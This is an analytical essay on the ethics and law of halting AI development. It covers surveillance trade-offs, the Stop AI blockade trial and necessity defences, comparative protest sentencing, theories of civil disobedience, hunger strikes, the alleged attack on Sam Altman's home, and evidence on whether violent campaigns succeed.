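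This could change if better training methods made ordinary computers dangerous. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. The best argument for their research ban is that restricting tens of thousands of specialists now might avoid having to monitor billions of people later. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, similarly concludes that if a method of mass destruction is cheap, easy and has no defence, the only protection may be to suppress the science that leads to it.

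### Surveillance and emergency powers

Bostrom warns that his remedies could be disastrous. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that something better was possible. Even a system built only for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, but isn't sure how well this would work.

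Bostrom also treats the possibility of a black ball as one reason to adopt these powers, but he does not say that the world should adopt them. His argument is about what would work, and he accepts that, for his hypothesis, one superpower imposing a solution on everybody else would be enough. A coalition could therefore do everything his argument requires and still fail most of the six tests.

Critics see the same danger in plans for an AI halt. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer thinks banning research and enforcing the ban with military force would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

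Governments tend to stretch powers they get in an emergency. Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act. The government later used its section on business records to collect data on millions of Americans' phone calls. A secret court approved this, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Emergencies can also last for decades. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later.

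MIRI's plan would involve watching far fewer people than Bostrom's freedom tags, since hardly any household owns $500,000 worth of AI chips. But it would also require lists of researchers, regular interviews and software that monitors their work, all of which a government could use against its critics. Congress could reduce this danger by banning any other use of the information and by letting courts hear challenges in public.

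Scher and colleagues reply that carrying on as now is more likely to lead to authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps ten people or fewer would have more power than anyone in history. This is a good answer to critics who expect superintelligence to be controllable, but it doesn't address those who think superintelligence is a fantasy, because they see the coalition's powers as the only real danger.

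A halt would also delay or lose some of AI's benefits. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that everyone reading the essay will die within a century without AI, and might not with it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year halt would allow 300 million deaths that could have been prevented. To save more lives than that out of 8 billion people, the halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 4 percentage points. Preventing half of all deaths is an extremely optimistic assumption, and existing AI could still help with medical research during a halt. But the calculation shows why someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably see a long halt as a terrible mistake.

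### Does a ban need a worldwide tyranny?

Some opponents go further and claim that only a worldwide tyranny could stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky answers that people once said much the same about nuclear weapons. In 1946, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that only an international government with a monopoly on serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars. Governments have since kept the number of nuclear states far below most early forecasts, and ordinary people never have to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. Yudkowsky thinks an AI ban would be similar, because most people would never spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre anyway.

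This is a good reply as long as superintelligence needs a big data centre. But Yudkowsky wants a ban without the gaps in the nuclear rules, and the closer a ban came to perfect, the more intrusive the policing would have to be, especially of small groups of researchers. A halt that lasted several years and accepted some risk of cheating would not need a tyranny, but one that had to work perfectly for a century might. Supporters should say which kind of halt they want.

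### Jailing one researcher

Suppose a researcher named Ruth lives in a member country that bans research on more efficient AI training. She secretly works on a new method at home with eight chips, which are legal for her to own, and police catch her. The law allows five years in prison.

One could try to decide the case by calculating the danger. Suppose Ruth's project had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a superintelligence that nobody would otherwise have built. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 times the chance that the superintelligence killed everyone.

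| Chance that superintelligence would kill everyone | Average deaths from Ruth's project |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 80 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 |

On these numbers, prison looks reasonable in the first two rows and arguably in the last. But the same calculation would justify jailing a hundred innocent researchers to stop Ruth. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The one-in-a-million figure is also invented. If the true figure were one in a trillion, the average would be well below one death even in the first row. No prosecutor could prove which figure was right.

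The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful to legislators than to Ruth's judge. If legislators have good reason to put it at 10% or 20%, a prison sentence for deliberately breaking the ban is proportionate. Governments already jail drunk drivers who hurt no one. If the best evidence pointed to 0.01%, the lost benefits would make the ban hard to justify, and five years in prison for breaking it would be cruel.

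The judge should ask whether the law treated Ruth fairly. Suppose an elected parliament passed the ban, and she could have asked the authorities whether her project was legal, as MIRI's draft would allow. Then she had a fair chance to obey, and could have campaigned against the law instead of breaking it. Her sincere belief that superintelligence is harmless might justify a shorter sentence but should not excuse her. The case is very different if officials added her method to the banned list ten days earlier without telling anyone, or if the army was using the same method in its own laboratory.

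Prison also has to be better than the alternatives. For a first offence, the government could confiscate Ruth's chips and ban her from AI work for a few years. It could also offer her a legal job. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan helped pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. If Ruth turned down the job and secretly started again, the case for prison would be much stronger.

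If an AI project posed a high danger but the law had given its developer no fair warning, the government could still take her chips and stop the project, just as health officials can quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong. But it would have no right to imprison her.

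## What happens to activists who block AI companies without state backing

Until a legislature passes a ban like the one Ruth broke, the law mostly protects AI companies from people who try to stop them. When activists block a company's doors, police usually remove them, ticket them and let them go. Prosecutors may then charge them with minor crimes such as trespass, but many of these cases end without a conviction. Jail is rare. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher from Berkeley, was probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), and her sentence was about a week.

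### The Stop AI case

On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could keep protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

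Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The word "riot" comes from the statute, and the official account describes no violence. Stop AI's founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, faced trespass charges in the same case, which arose from several blockades between October 2024 and February 2025.

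The defendants wanted Altman as a witness. Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* reports that someone served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event. Reichstadter expected Altman to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity", according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. One judge left the decision on the subpoena to the trial judge, and the court quashed it in December 2025.

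The three defendants' trial was due to start on November 21, but the court postponed it. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that police had already booked Reichstadter for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI. Kirchner missed the November hearing on the same day that OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that the authorities linked to him. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest, and he then disappeared. Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. The original charges did not deter Reichstadter, whom police arrested again at Anthropic in November 2026. It is unclear what became of those charges.

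The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, although Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at UC Berkeley, had testified for the defence. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said this was "because of first amendment issues". The conviction for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business remained, so the dismissal does not mean that the Constitution protects chaining a company's door. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve only seven because each day served counted as two. She also had to keep at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on August 14.

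The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is strong language for a blockade that police ended by cutting a chain, though a chained exit could be dangerous in a fire. Holdo (2026) recounts in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that the physicist Max Tegmark found the trial farcical because a 69-year-old went to jail for a nonviolent protest while executives who say their products may cause human extinction did not. But the jury had to decide whether Kaufmyn had broken the law, and no law made it a crime to build the products, so anger like Tegmark's is better directed at Congress than at the jury.

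### Did the jury consider necessity?

Kaufmyn hardly disputed the facts. He planned to use the necessity defense, the plea that a crime was justified because it prevented a greater and imminent harm. Shortly before the trial, the judge had not decided whether to allow it. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would take ten days if the judge allowed the defense and less if not, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

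The jury probably heard at least part of the argument that fear of AI justified breaking the law. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), jurors were not convinced by it, which suggests that someone had asked them to consider it. Russell's appearance also suggests this, since establishing who sat in front of a door doesn't require an AI expert. In a separate case, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal judge told Russell not to discuss extinction at all, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

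The expert's testimony doesn't prove that the jurors were told they could acquit on grounds of necessity, because a judge can let an expert describe a danger just to help explain what the defendant intended. But if they did have that option, the verdict is worse news for Stop AI than a refusal by the judge would have been, because twelve San Franciscans would have listened to one of the best-known critics of the AI companies and convicted anyway.

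### What a defendant has to prove

Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who pleads necessity has to show that each of these was more likely true than not:

- The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to someone.
- There was no adequate legal alternative.
- The act did not create a greater danger than the one it was meant to prevent.
- The defendant believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too.
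- The defendant had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The Intercept (2023) describes how animal-rights activists like to compare themselves to a person who breaks into a car to save a suffocating dog. That person would meet every condition. Activists who block an AI company can easily meet some of them, since they did not create the danger, a locked lobby does much less harm than human extinction would, and Kaufmyn's belief was evidently sincere. They have far more trouble meeting the conditions about the emergency, legal alternatives, and the belief that the act would help.

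Reichstadter claims a right to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". Courts usually treat a threat as an emergency only if it will happen very soon unless somebody acts, and in February 2025 hardly anyone thought OpenAI was about to finish building a superintelligence.

On April 30, 2026, a California appeal court's decision in *People v. Hsiung* made this condition harder for activists to meet. Wayne Hsiung co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, whose members enter farms and take away animals they believe are suffering. A jury in Sonoma County convicted him in 2023 over visits to a chicken farm and a duck farm, after the judge refused to let him plead necessity. According to Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the appeal court agreed with that refusal mainly because the activists had planned the visits. They had consulted lawyers,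 hired a vet and trained teams, and both visits took place around the time of an animal-rights conference in Berkeley. The court thought people with that much time could not claim that an emergency had left them no choice.

This reasoning is a little unfair, because people can prepare for months for an emergency that turns out to be real, as lifeboat crews do. But it closely fits Stop AI, which had been blocking OpenAI's doors for months, since a blockade requires a chain, a lock and volunteers who have agreed on a date. The same court hears appeals from San Francisco, so the next Stop AI defendant will probably have to deal with the ruling.

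**Legal alternatives.** Hsiung also lost because California lets private citizens ask officials to act on animal cruelty, and there was no evidence that he had tried. For AI, the alternatives include writing to Congress, standing for election and suing, as Public Citizen later did. Most courts ask only whether a lawful route exists, though activists can argue that these routes are too slow.

The best-known statement of that view is *United States v. Schoon*, which a federal appeal court decided in 1991. In 1989 about thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood on the walls. The court called this indirect civil disobedience, meaning that the protesters broke a law they did not object to in order to protest something else. It ruled that necessity is never a defence in such cases. Its reasons were that opposing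 a government policy does not make the policy a legal harm, that a protest cannot end the policy unless Congress changes its mind, and that people can always petition Congress.

*Schoon* does not bind California's own courts, but Kaufmyn's blockade was also indirect civil disobedience, since Stop AI does not object to trespass laws in general. A supporter could argue that splashing fake blood in Tucson could not stop a war in El Salvador, whereas OpenAI's employees are building the technology that Stop AI fears, so a blockade that stopped them would reduce the danger without action by Congress.

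**Whether the act could prevent the harm.** To prevent the harm, a blockade would have to stop AI companies for a long time, and blocking a lobby barely slows them. Their models are trained in data centres elsewhere, and their staff can work on laptops. The blockade on February 22, 2025 also took place on a Saturday. In November 2026, protesters blocked the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters for about two and a half hours. Even if that had stopped all of Anthropic's work, it would take 288 such blockades to delay the company by a month, and its rivals would keep working in the meantime.

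The conditions are also hard to meet together, so a short blockade of an office would probably not satisfy a court on any timetable. If superintelligence is years away, activists have time to campaign for a law. If it is days away, the emergency is real, but blocking an office for an afternoon will not prevent it.

### When a court let the jury decide

In October 2016, the climate activist Ken Ward cut a chain at a pipeline site in Washington state and closed a valve, which stopped Canadian oil from flowing to refineries. The trial judge did not allow a necessity defense. One jury could not agree on a verdict, and a second convicted Ward of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the state's court of appeals overturned the conviction because Ward had a constitutional right to present that defense to the jury.

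It helped Ward that Washington's version of the defence does not separately require an emergency. He could also show decades of lawful campaigning that had not worked, so a jury might reasonably conclude that the legal alternatives were inadequate. Closing the valve also directly stopped the oil. The closest equivalent for AI would be shutting down a data centre, which would bring much more serious charges than sitting outside an office. Prosecutors had charged Ward with sabotage as well as burglary.

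*Ward* is of limited help to activists. The ruling gave Ward a chance to persuade a jury but did not acquit him. In 2021 Washington's supreme court was stricter with a pastor who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil, finding that he had reasonable legal alternatives even though he considered them ineffective.

*People v. Hsiung* left activists a narrower defense. Some crimes require a specific intent, and a sincere mistake about the law can show that a defendant lacked it. Lawyers had told Hsiung that his plan was legal, so the court held that he should have been allowed to tell the jury he honestly but wrongly believed necessity would protect him. It reversed two of his convictions for this reason. One was for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, a crime Kaufmyn was also convicted of.

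This will not help activists much, because it does not apply to simply refusing to leave private property, and the court upheld Hsiung's conviction for that. An activist who has read the ruling can also hardly claim the same mistaken belief that necessity covers a planned trespass. Simpson, whose law-firm post offers advice to farm owners, adds that a convenient opinion from a sympathetic lawyer is weak evidence of good faith.

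### How the punishments compare

Kaufmyn's sentence was lenient by the standards of recent protest cases, particularly British ones.

| Case | What the activists did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four people at Anthropic, San Francisco, November 2026 | Blocked the front doors | A ticket, a court date and release |
| Kaufmyn, San Francisco, 2025 | Sat in front of a chained door and refused to leave | 14 days in jail, seven to serve |
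| Hsiung, Sonoma County, 2018 and 2019 | Entered two farms with others, who took 70 birds | 90 days in jail and two years' probation, before the appeal |
| Seven people on the Golden Gate Bridge, 2024 | Stopped traffic for four hours | Several misdemeanor convictions each, with a maximum of about five years |
| Daniel Day, London, 2025 | Climbed the tower that houses Big Ben | 14 months in prison, suspended for two years |
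| Four Just Stop Oil activists, Manchester, 2024 | Planned to glue themselves to an airport taxiway | 18 to 30 months in prison |
| Two Just Stop Oil activists, London, 2022 | Threw soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, damaging the frame | 20 months and two years in prison |

The four protesters arrested at Anthropic's headquarters had not yet had their cases heard in court. A police lieutenant said officers would ticket and release them (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Their cases may go further than a ticket, since Kaufmyn's also began with a citation.

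The verdicts on the Golden Gate Bridge protest came on July 2, 2026. Mission Local (2026) describes how seven people had stopped their cars in a row to protest against the war in Gaza and linked arms through pipes. Jurors convicted them of several misdemeanors but could not agree on the most serious charge, felony conspiracy, on which ten of the twelve had voted guilty. On trespass to interfere with a business, eleven voted not guilty. So a San Francisco jury very nearly rejected a charge much like one on which another convicted Kaufmyn. Most of the people arrested on the bridge got off lightly. Of the 26 whom Jenkins charged, 18 faced only misdemeanors, and the courts dismissed or diverted all of those cases. (Diversion usually means that the court drops a case once the defendant has done something such as community service.)

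British judges can be much harsher because a 2022 law allows up to ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance. Harm to bystanders matters a great deal in sentencing. In Day's case, Baumgartner's *Sentencing Remarks* (2026) counted about 100,000 bus passengers whose journeys were disrupted and roughly £67,000 in losses to Parliament. The judge said Day's planning showed high culpability, but suspended the sentence partly because Day had not offended since.

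Police stopped the Manchester activists before they reached the airport, so they harmed no one. But MacAdam (2025), in *Sentencing remarks*, based the punishment on the harm they had intended, which was hours of disruption at a major airport at the height of the holiday season. All four had records or were on bail for other protests. Their earlier punishments had been much lighter, and two of them had received community orders for aggravated trespass, which means trespassing to disrupt a lawful activity. Those orders are probably a more useful comparison for someone thinking of blocking Google DeepMind's doors in London, at least for a first offence that leaves the street open.

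Activists who damage property usually face worse consequences, but juries are unpredictable. In 2023 a London jury acquitted nine women who had broken windows at HSBC's headquarters, causing about £500,000 of damage. The women had argued that the bank's owners would have consented to the damage if they had fully understood climate change. The next year the Court of Appeal largely ruled out that defence.

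Index on Censorship points out that prison for peaceful climate protesters is fairly new in Britain, and activists there complain that police who used to help protests go smoothly now shut them down. Stop AI's members might face something similar if they moved from blocking doorways to blocking bridges and airports. The comparison suggests that the punishment depends mostly on how many outsiders a protest affects, and much less on how dangerous the activists think the company is, although MacAdam did accept that acting on a strongly held belief reduced the defendants' culpability.

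### Whether it can be right to block a company's doors

An illegal act can still be right. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the most influential account of when this is so in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change the law or government policy. People who do it appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and they accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general.

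Kaufmyn's blockade fits most of this definition. It was nonviolent and happened in daylight, and Kaufmyn told reporters, "I'm willing to accept the consequences." Unlike the court in *Schoon*, Rawls allows protesters to break a law other than the one they oppose, because sometimes they have no reasonable way to break the one they oppose.

MacAdam might have been less impressed, since Kaufmyn also pleaded not guilty. The judge told the Manchester activists that people in the "long and honourable tradition" of civil disobedience admit what they did and take their punishment. There was a good deal of evidence against those activists, including messages set to delete automatically and an attempt to clog the courts. But a person can plead not guilty and still accept the result. Someone who thinks the law allows an act in an emergency has good reason to ask a jury, and Kaufmyn went to jail when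 the jury disagreed.

Rawls sets three conditions for civil disobedience to be justified in a nearly just society. It should target a substantial and clear injustice, such as denying a minority the vote. The protesters should already have tried normal political appeals in good faith and failed. And if many groups have equally good reasons to break the law, they should limit their disobedience enough that respect for the law does not collapse.

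A few dozen people blocking a doorway meet the last condition, because they do not threaten the legal order. Whether they meet the second, that lawful appeals have failed, is debatable. By February 2025 campaigners had spent about two years writing letters and holding marches and had achieved very little. Since then, members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and the sponsors' party has won control of Congress, so the argument that lawful appeals have failed is weaker now than it was in 2025.

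The first condition is the hardest to meet. When Black students sat at whites-only lunch counters in 1960, anyone could see the injustice, whereas the harm from superintelligence is a forecast that experts dispute. Activists can reply that the companies themselves admit the danger. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and exposing people to such a risk without asking them looks unjust even if disaster is unlikely. This argument would be easier to accept if every developer were reckless, but Anthropic says it builds AI partly because someone less careful would otherwise do so. Whether Anthropic is wronging anyone then depends on whether someone less careful really would, and a reasonable person could be unsure.

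Rawls would find it harder to justify Stop AI's idea of stopping AGI by repeated barricades, since the barricades are meant to work even if the majority disagrees.

Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, takes a broader view in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Philosophers often argue that people must obey the law out of fairness, or because they have a duty to support just institutions or to rescue others from danger. Delmas argues that under serious injustice the same duties can require people to break the law. She thinks they may also do so in "uncivil" ways, such as acting secretly, damaging property or trying to avoid punishment. Her examples include leaking government secrets and smuggling migrants to safety. She still sets limits, including respect for other people's lives and basic interests.

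The duty to rescue is probably the best foundation for a blockade. If a neighbour's house is on fire, a passer-by should break the door down without waiting for permission. But a rescuer needs good evidence of the fire and some reason to think that breaking the door will help. Delmas's view would permit more kinds of protest against AI companies than Rawls's, but activists would still have to meet both conditions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and has found a tactic that works could use Delmas's view to defend quite drastic nonviolent action. A protest that delays a company by an afternoon has to be justified almost entirely by its effect on public opinion.

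### The movement's argument with itself

Campaigners were arguing about that effect in late 2026. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. PauseAI tells everyone at its protests to obey the law. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how other movements turned to sit-ins and blockades after years of ignored warnings.

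Protesters expressed both attitudes on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Around noon dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway, and police made the four arrests at about 2:30 p.m. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who helped block the entrance, called the building "a crime scene" and said people had to take direct action there. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, said the next step was for governments to ban the technology, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Police also arrested protesters outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York that morning.

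Kaufmyn has moved some way towards Ladish's position. After the sentencing, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning its attention to San Francisco's City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". The city cannot ban superintelligence, but activists can meet its politicians more easily than they can meet Altman.

The trial suggests that punishment attracts more attention than protest. About 20 Stop AI members came to a press conference just before it, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to come after receiving the press release. When Kaufmyn went to jail, newspapers in Britain and Israel covered the story. However, readers may feel sorry for a jailed, grandmotherly protester without supporting a ban.

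Hunger strikes are usually legal, so they can comply with PauseAI's rule, but they still divide campaigners because the striker could die. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days in September 2025, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, and asked Amodei for a meeting. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that the strikes won press coverage but no response from either company.

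Elliot Callender, who is 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on November 23, 2026, and was still fasting on December 2. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that the main demand is for Anthropic to "stop doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement. Callender says the strike could last 40 days or more, but meeting any one of eight conditions, listed in TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), would end it. One condition is that Anthropic stop all AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, which it will not do. Another is that it put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on its products. That would be embarrassing but cheap, and the company has already said something similar to investors. Other conditions have nothing to do with Anthropic, such as Callender's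 health getting worse than a limit set in advance.

Readers of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a forum post about the 2025 strike, disagreed sharply. One reported the post to the moderators, because they thought the strike would impress only people already worried about AI and would encourage others to harm themselves for attention. Another replied that community members were far too quick to decide that hunger strikes do not work. Elsewhere, a critic argued that anyone who risks their life for a cause should first work out carefully how the sacrifice would help, and that the strikers had not.

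The 1981 hunger strike in Northern Ireland gives the critics some support. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death, after 46 to 73 days without food. The British government refused to give in during the strike, but soon afterwards it let the prisoners wear their own clothes, and over time it met most of their other demands. The strikers had a large movement behind them, and voters had elected one of them, Bobby Sands, to Parliament before he died. Callender has had a few companions, one of whom planned to fast for four days. A 40-day strike would be only six days shorter than the shortest of those fatal fasts, and Anthropic has shown no sign of meeting the demand.

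## Violence and threats: legal consequences and effects on the cause

Prosecutors say that in April 2026 a man who feared AI tried to kill Sam Altman. He could be sentenced to life in prison, whereas Kaufmyn spent a week in jail for blocking OpenAI's door.

### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*), he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Neither incident injured anyone. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the headquarters and found a document that called for killing the heads of AI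 companies.

The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the state charged Moreno-Gama with trying to murder Altman and a security guard at the house. He also faces federal charges.

| Court | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson, possession of a destructive device, attempted criminal threats | 19 years to life |
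| Federal | Attempted destruction of property with explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

The attack led to a firearm charge because federal law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm. The US Attorney also promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Domestic terrorism is not a separate federal crime, but the label can lengthen a sentence.

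Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). To prove attempted murder, prosecutors must show that he meant to kill someone. The fire damaged only a gate, and Newsday noted that officials had not said whether Altman was at home. But the document could be strong evidence of intent, since federal prosecutors say Moreno-Gama admitted in it to trying to kill Altman.

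At a hearing on July 8, the defence said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion into mental health treatment, but the defence was not yet asking for it (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Police had also been looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), though the call alone is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

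The Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI also condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never held a role in the group. He had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". This could also refer to lawful action, such as writing to Congress.

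### The lockdown at OpenAI

Five months before the attack, on November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside their offices. An internal message warned that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", WIRED reported. The next day Stop AI identified him as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders.

Most of what the public knows about Kirchner's conduct that week is allegation. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at several OpenAI offices, and someone on a police radio recording said he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said he assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and that he made statements renouncing nonviolence. But the group said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon. OpenAI's security team told staff it saw no sign of an active threat.

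Nobody attacked the offices. KQED reported that the warrant for Kirchner's arrest was for failing to appear at a hearing in the blockade case, not for making threats. He was still missing in July 2026, so the public has not heard his account.

### One group that stops all the others

Long before Stop AI existed, some AI researchers were discussing whether a small group might have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky called such a step a "pivotal act". In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he described it as a large task that a group would carry out with an AI it could control, so that nobody else could build one that destroys the world. His example, which was not his actual plan, was burning every graphics processor, the type of chip companies use to train AI. He used it to illustrate how powerful the group's AI would have to be.

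The case for a pivotal act depends on the short lag between developers. If a careful company builds a superintelligence it can control, and its nearest rival is three months behind, governments have three months to agree on a halt. If they fail, the careful company may be the only one able to stop the rival.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had already argued against this in April 2022, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. Critch thought that planning to shut down other AI projects by force would breed distrust and conflict long before anyone carried out the plan. Suppose that each of five companies thinks any given rival has a 10% chance of having such a plan. Each would then see about a 34% chance that at least one of its four rivals had one, and would have a strong reason to speed up and keep its safety research to itself.

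Even if the companies already distrust one another and race, they can still cooperate to some extent. Four of them endorsed slower development in September 2026, and a secret plan to disable the others would put such cooperation at risk. Critch did not oppose all enforcement. An institution with recognised authority could restrict dangerous AI without causing the same fear. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty.

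The argument for a pivotal act does not justify attacking an executive's house, because it depends on having an AI powerful enough to stop every rival at once, and no protester has one. An attacker would cause the distrust that Critch describes without stopping any developer, since the company would appoint a new chief executive.

### How violent campaigns have done

The best-known evidence that violence is a poor tactic is in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a country. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is mainly because more people will join a nonviolent campaign. The average one had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as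 many as the average violent one. Soldiers and officials are also more willing to change sides when a campaign isn't attacking them.

The difference could partly reflect which campaigns got into the data, since nonviolent campaigns that collapse early may leave little trace. If there were 50 unrecorded failures for every 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns, the true success rate for nonviolent campaigns would be 35%. Lowering it to 26% would take more than 100 unrecorded failures, and some violent failures are probably missing too. People may also turn to violence mainly against the harshest governments, which are hard to beat by any method. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences such as how democratic a country was, but no adjustment can capture everything that makes people choose violence.

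Many of the campaigns that researchers have called nonviolent also included some rioting. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that both riots and peaceful protests were associated with political liberalisation. This is a good reason to doubt that a movement must be entirely peaceful to win. But a riot during an uprising against a dictator is very different from an attack on one person's home in a democracy.

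Terrorist groups are a closer comparison. Max Abrahms (2006) found that 28 groups listed by the US government as terrorist organisations had achieved only 3 of their 42 policy aims. Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worst. The list may leave out some successes, because a group that wins can become the government. The African National Congress had an armed wing and has governed South Africa since 1994, although strikes, boycotts and sanctions make it hard to tell how much the armed wing contributed to its rise to power.

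### What violence does to public support

Campaigners for a halt in a democracy need voters' support, so Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black protests in the 1960s may be more useful than research on revolutions. Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by between 1.6% and 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he compared places that were wet and dry during the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain kept some people off the streets and should not otherwise have affected how people voted in November. He estimated that the riots moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which was probably enough to make Richard Nixon president.

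Riots can change more than votes. In 1968, a week after Martin Luther King was killed and riots broke out, President Johnson signed a law against racial discrimination in housing that had been stuck in Congress. The same law also made it a federal crime to cross state lines to start a riot. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Violence evidently does not always reduce support for a movement, but it is risky, and in 1968 the civil rights movement probably lost much more from it than it gained.

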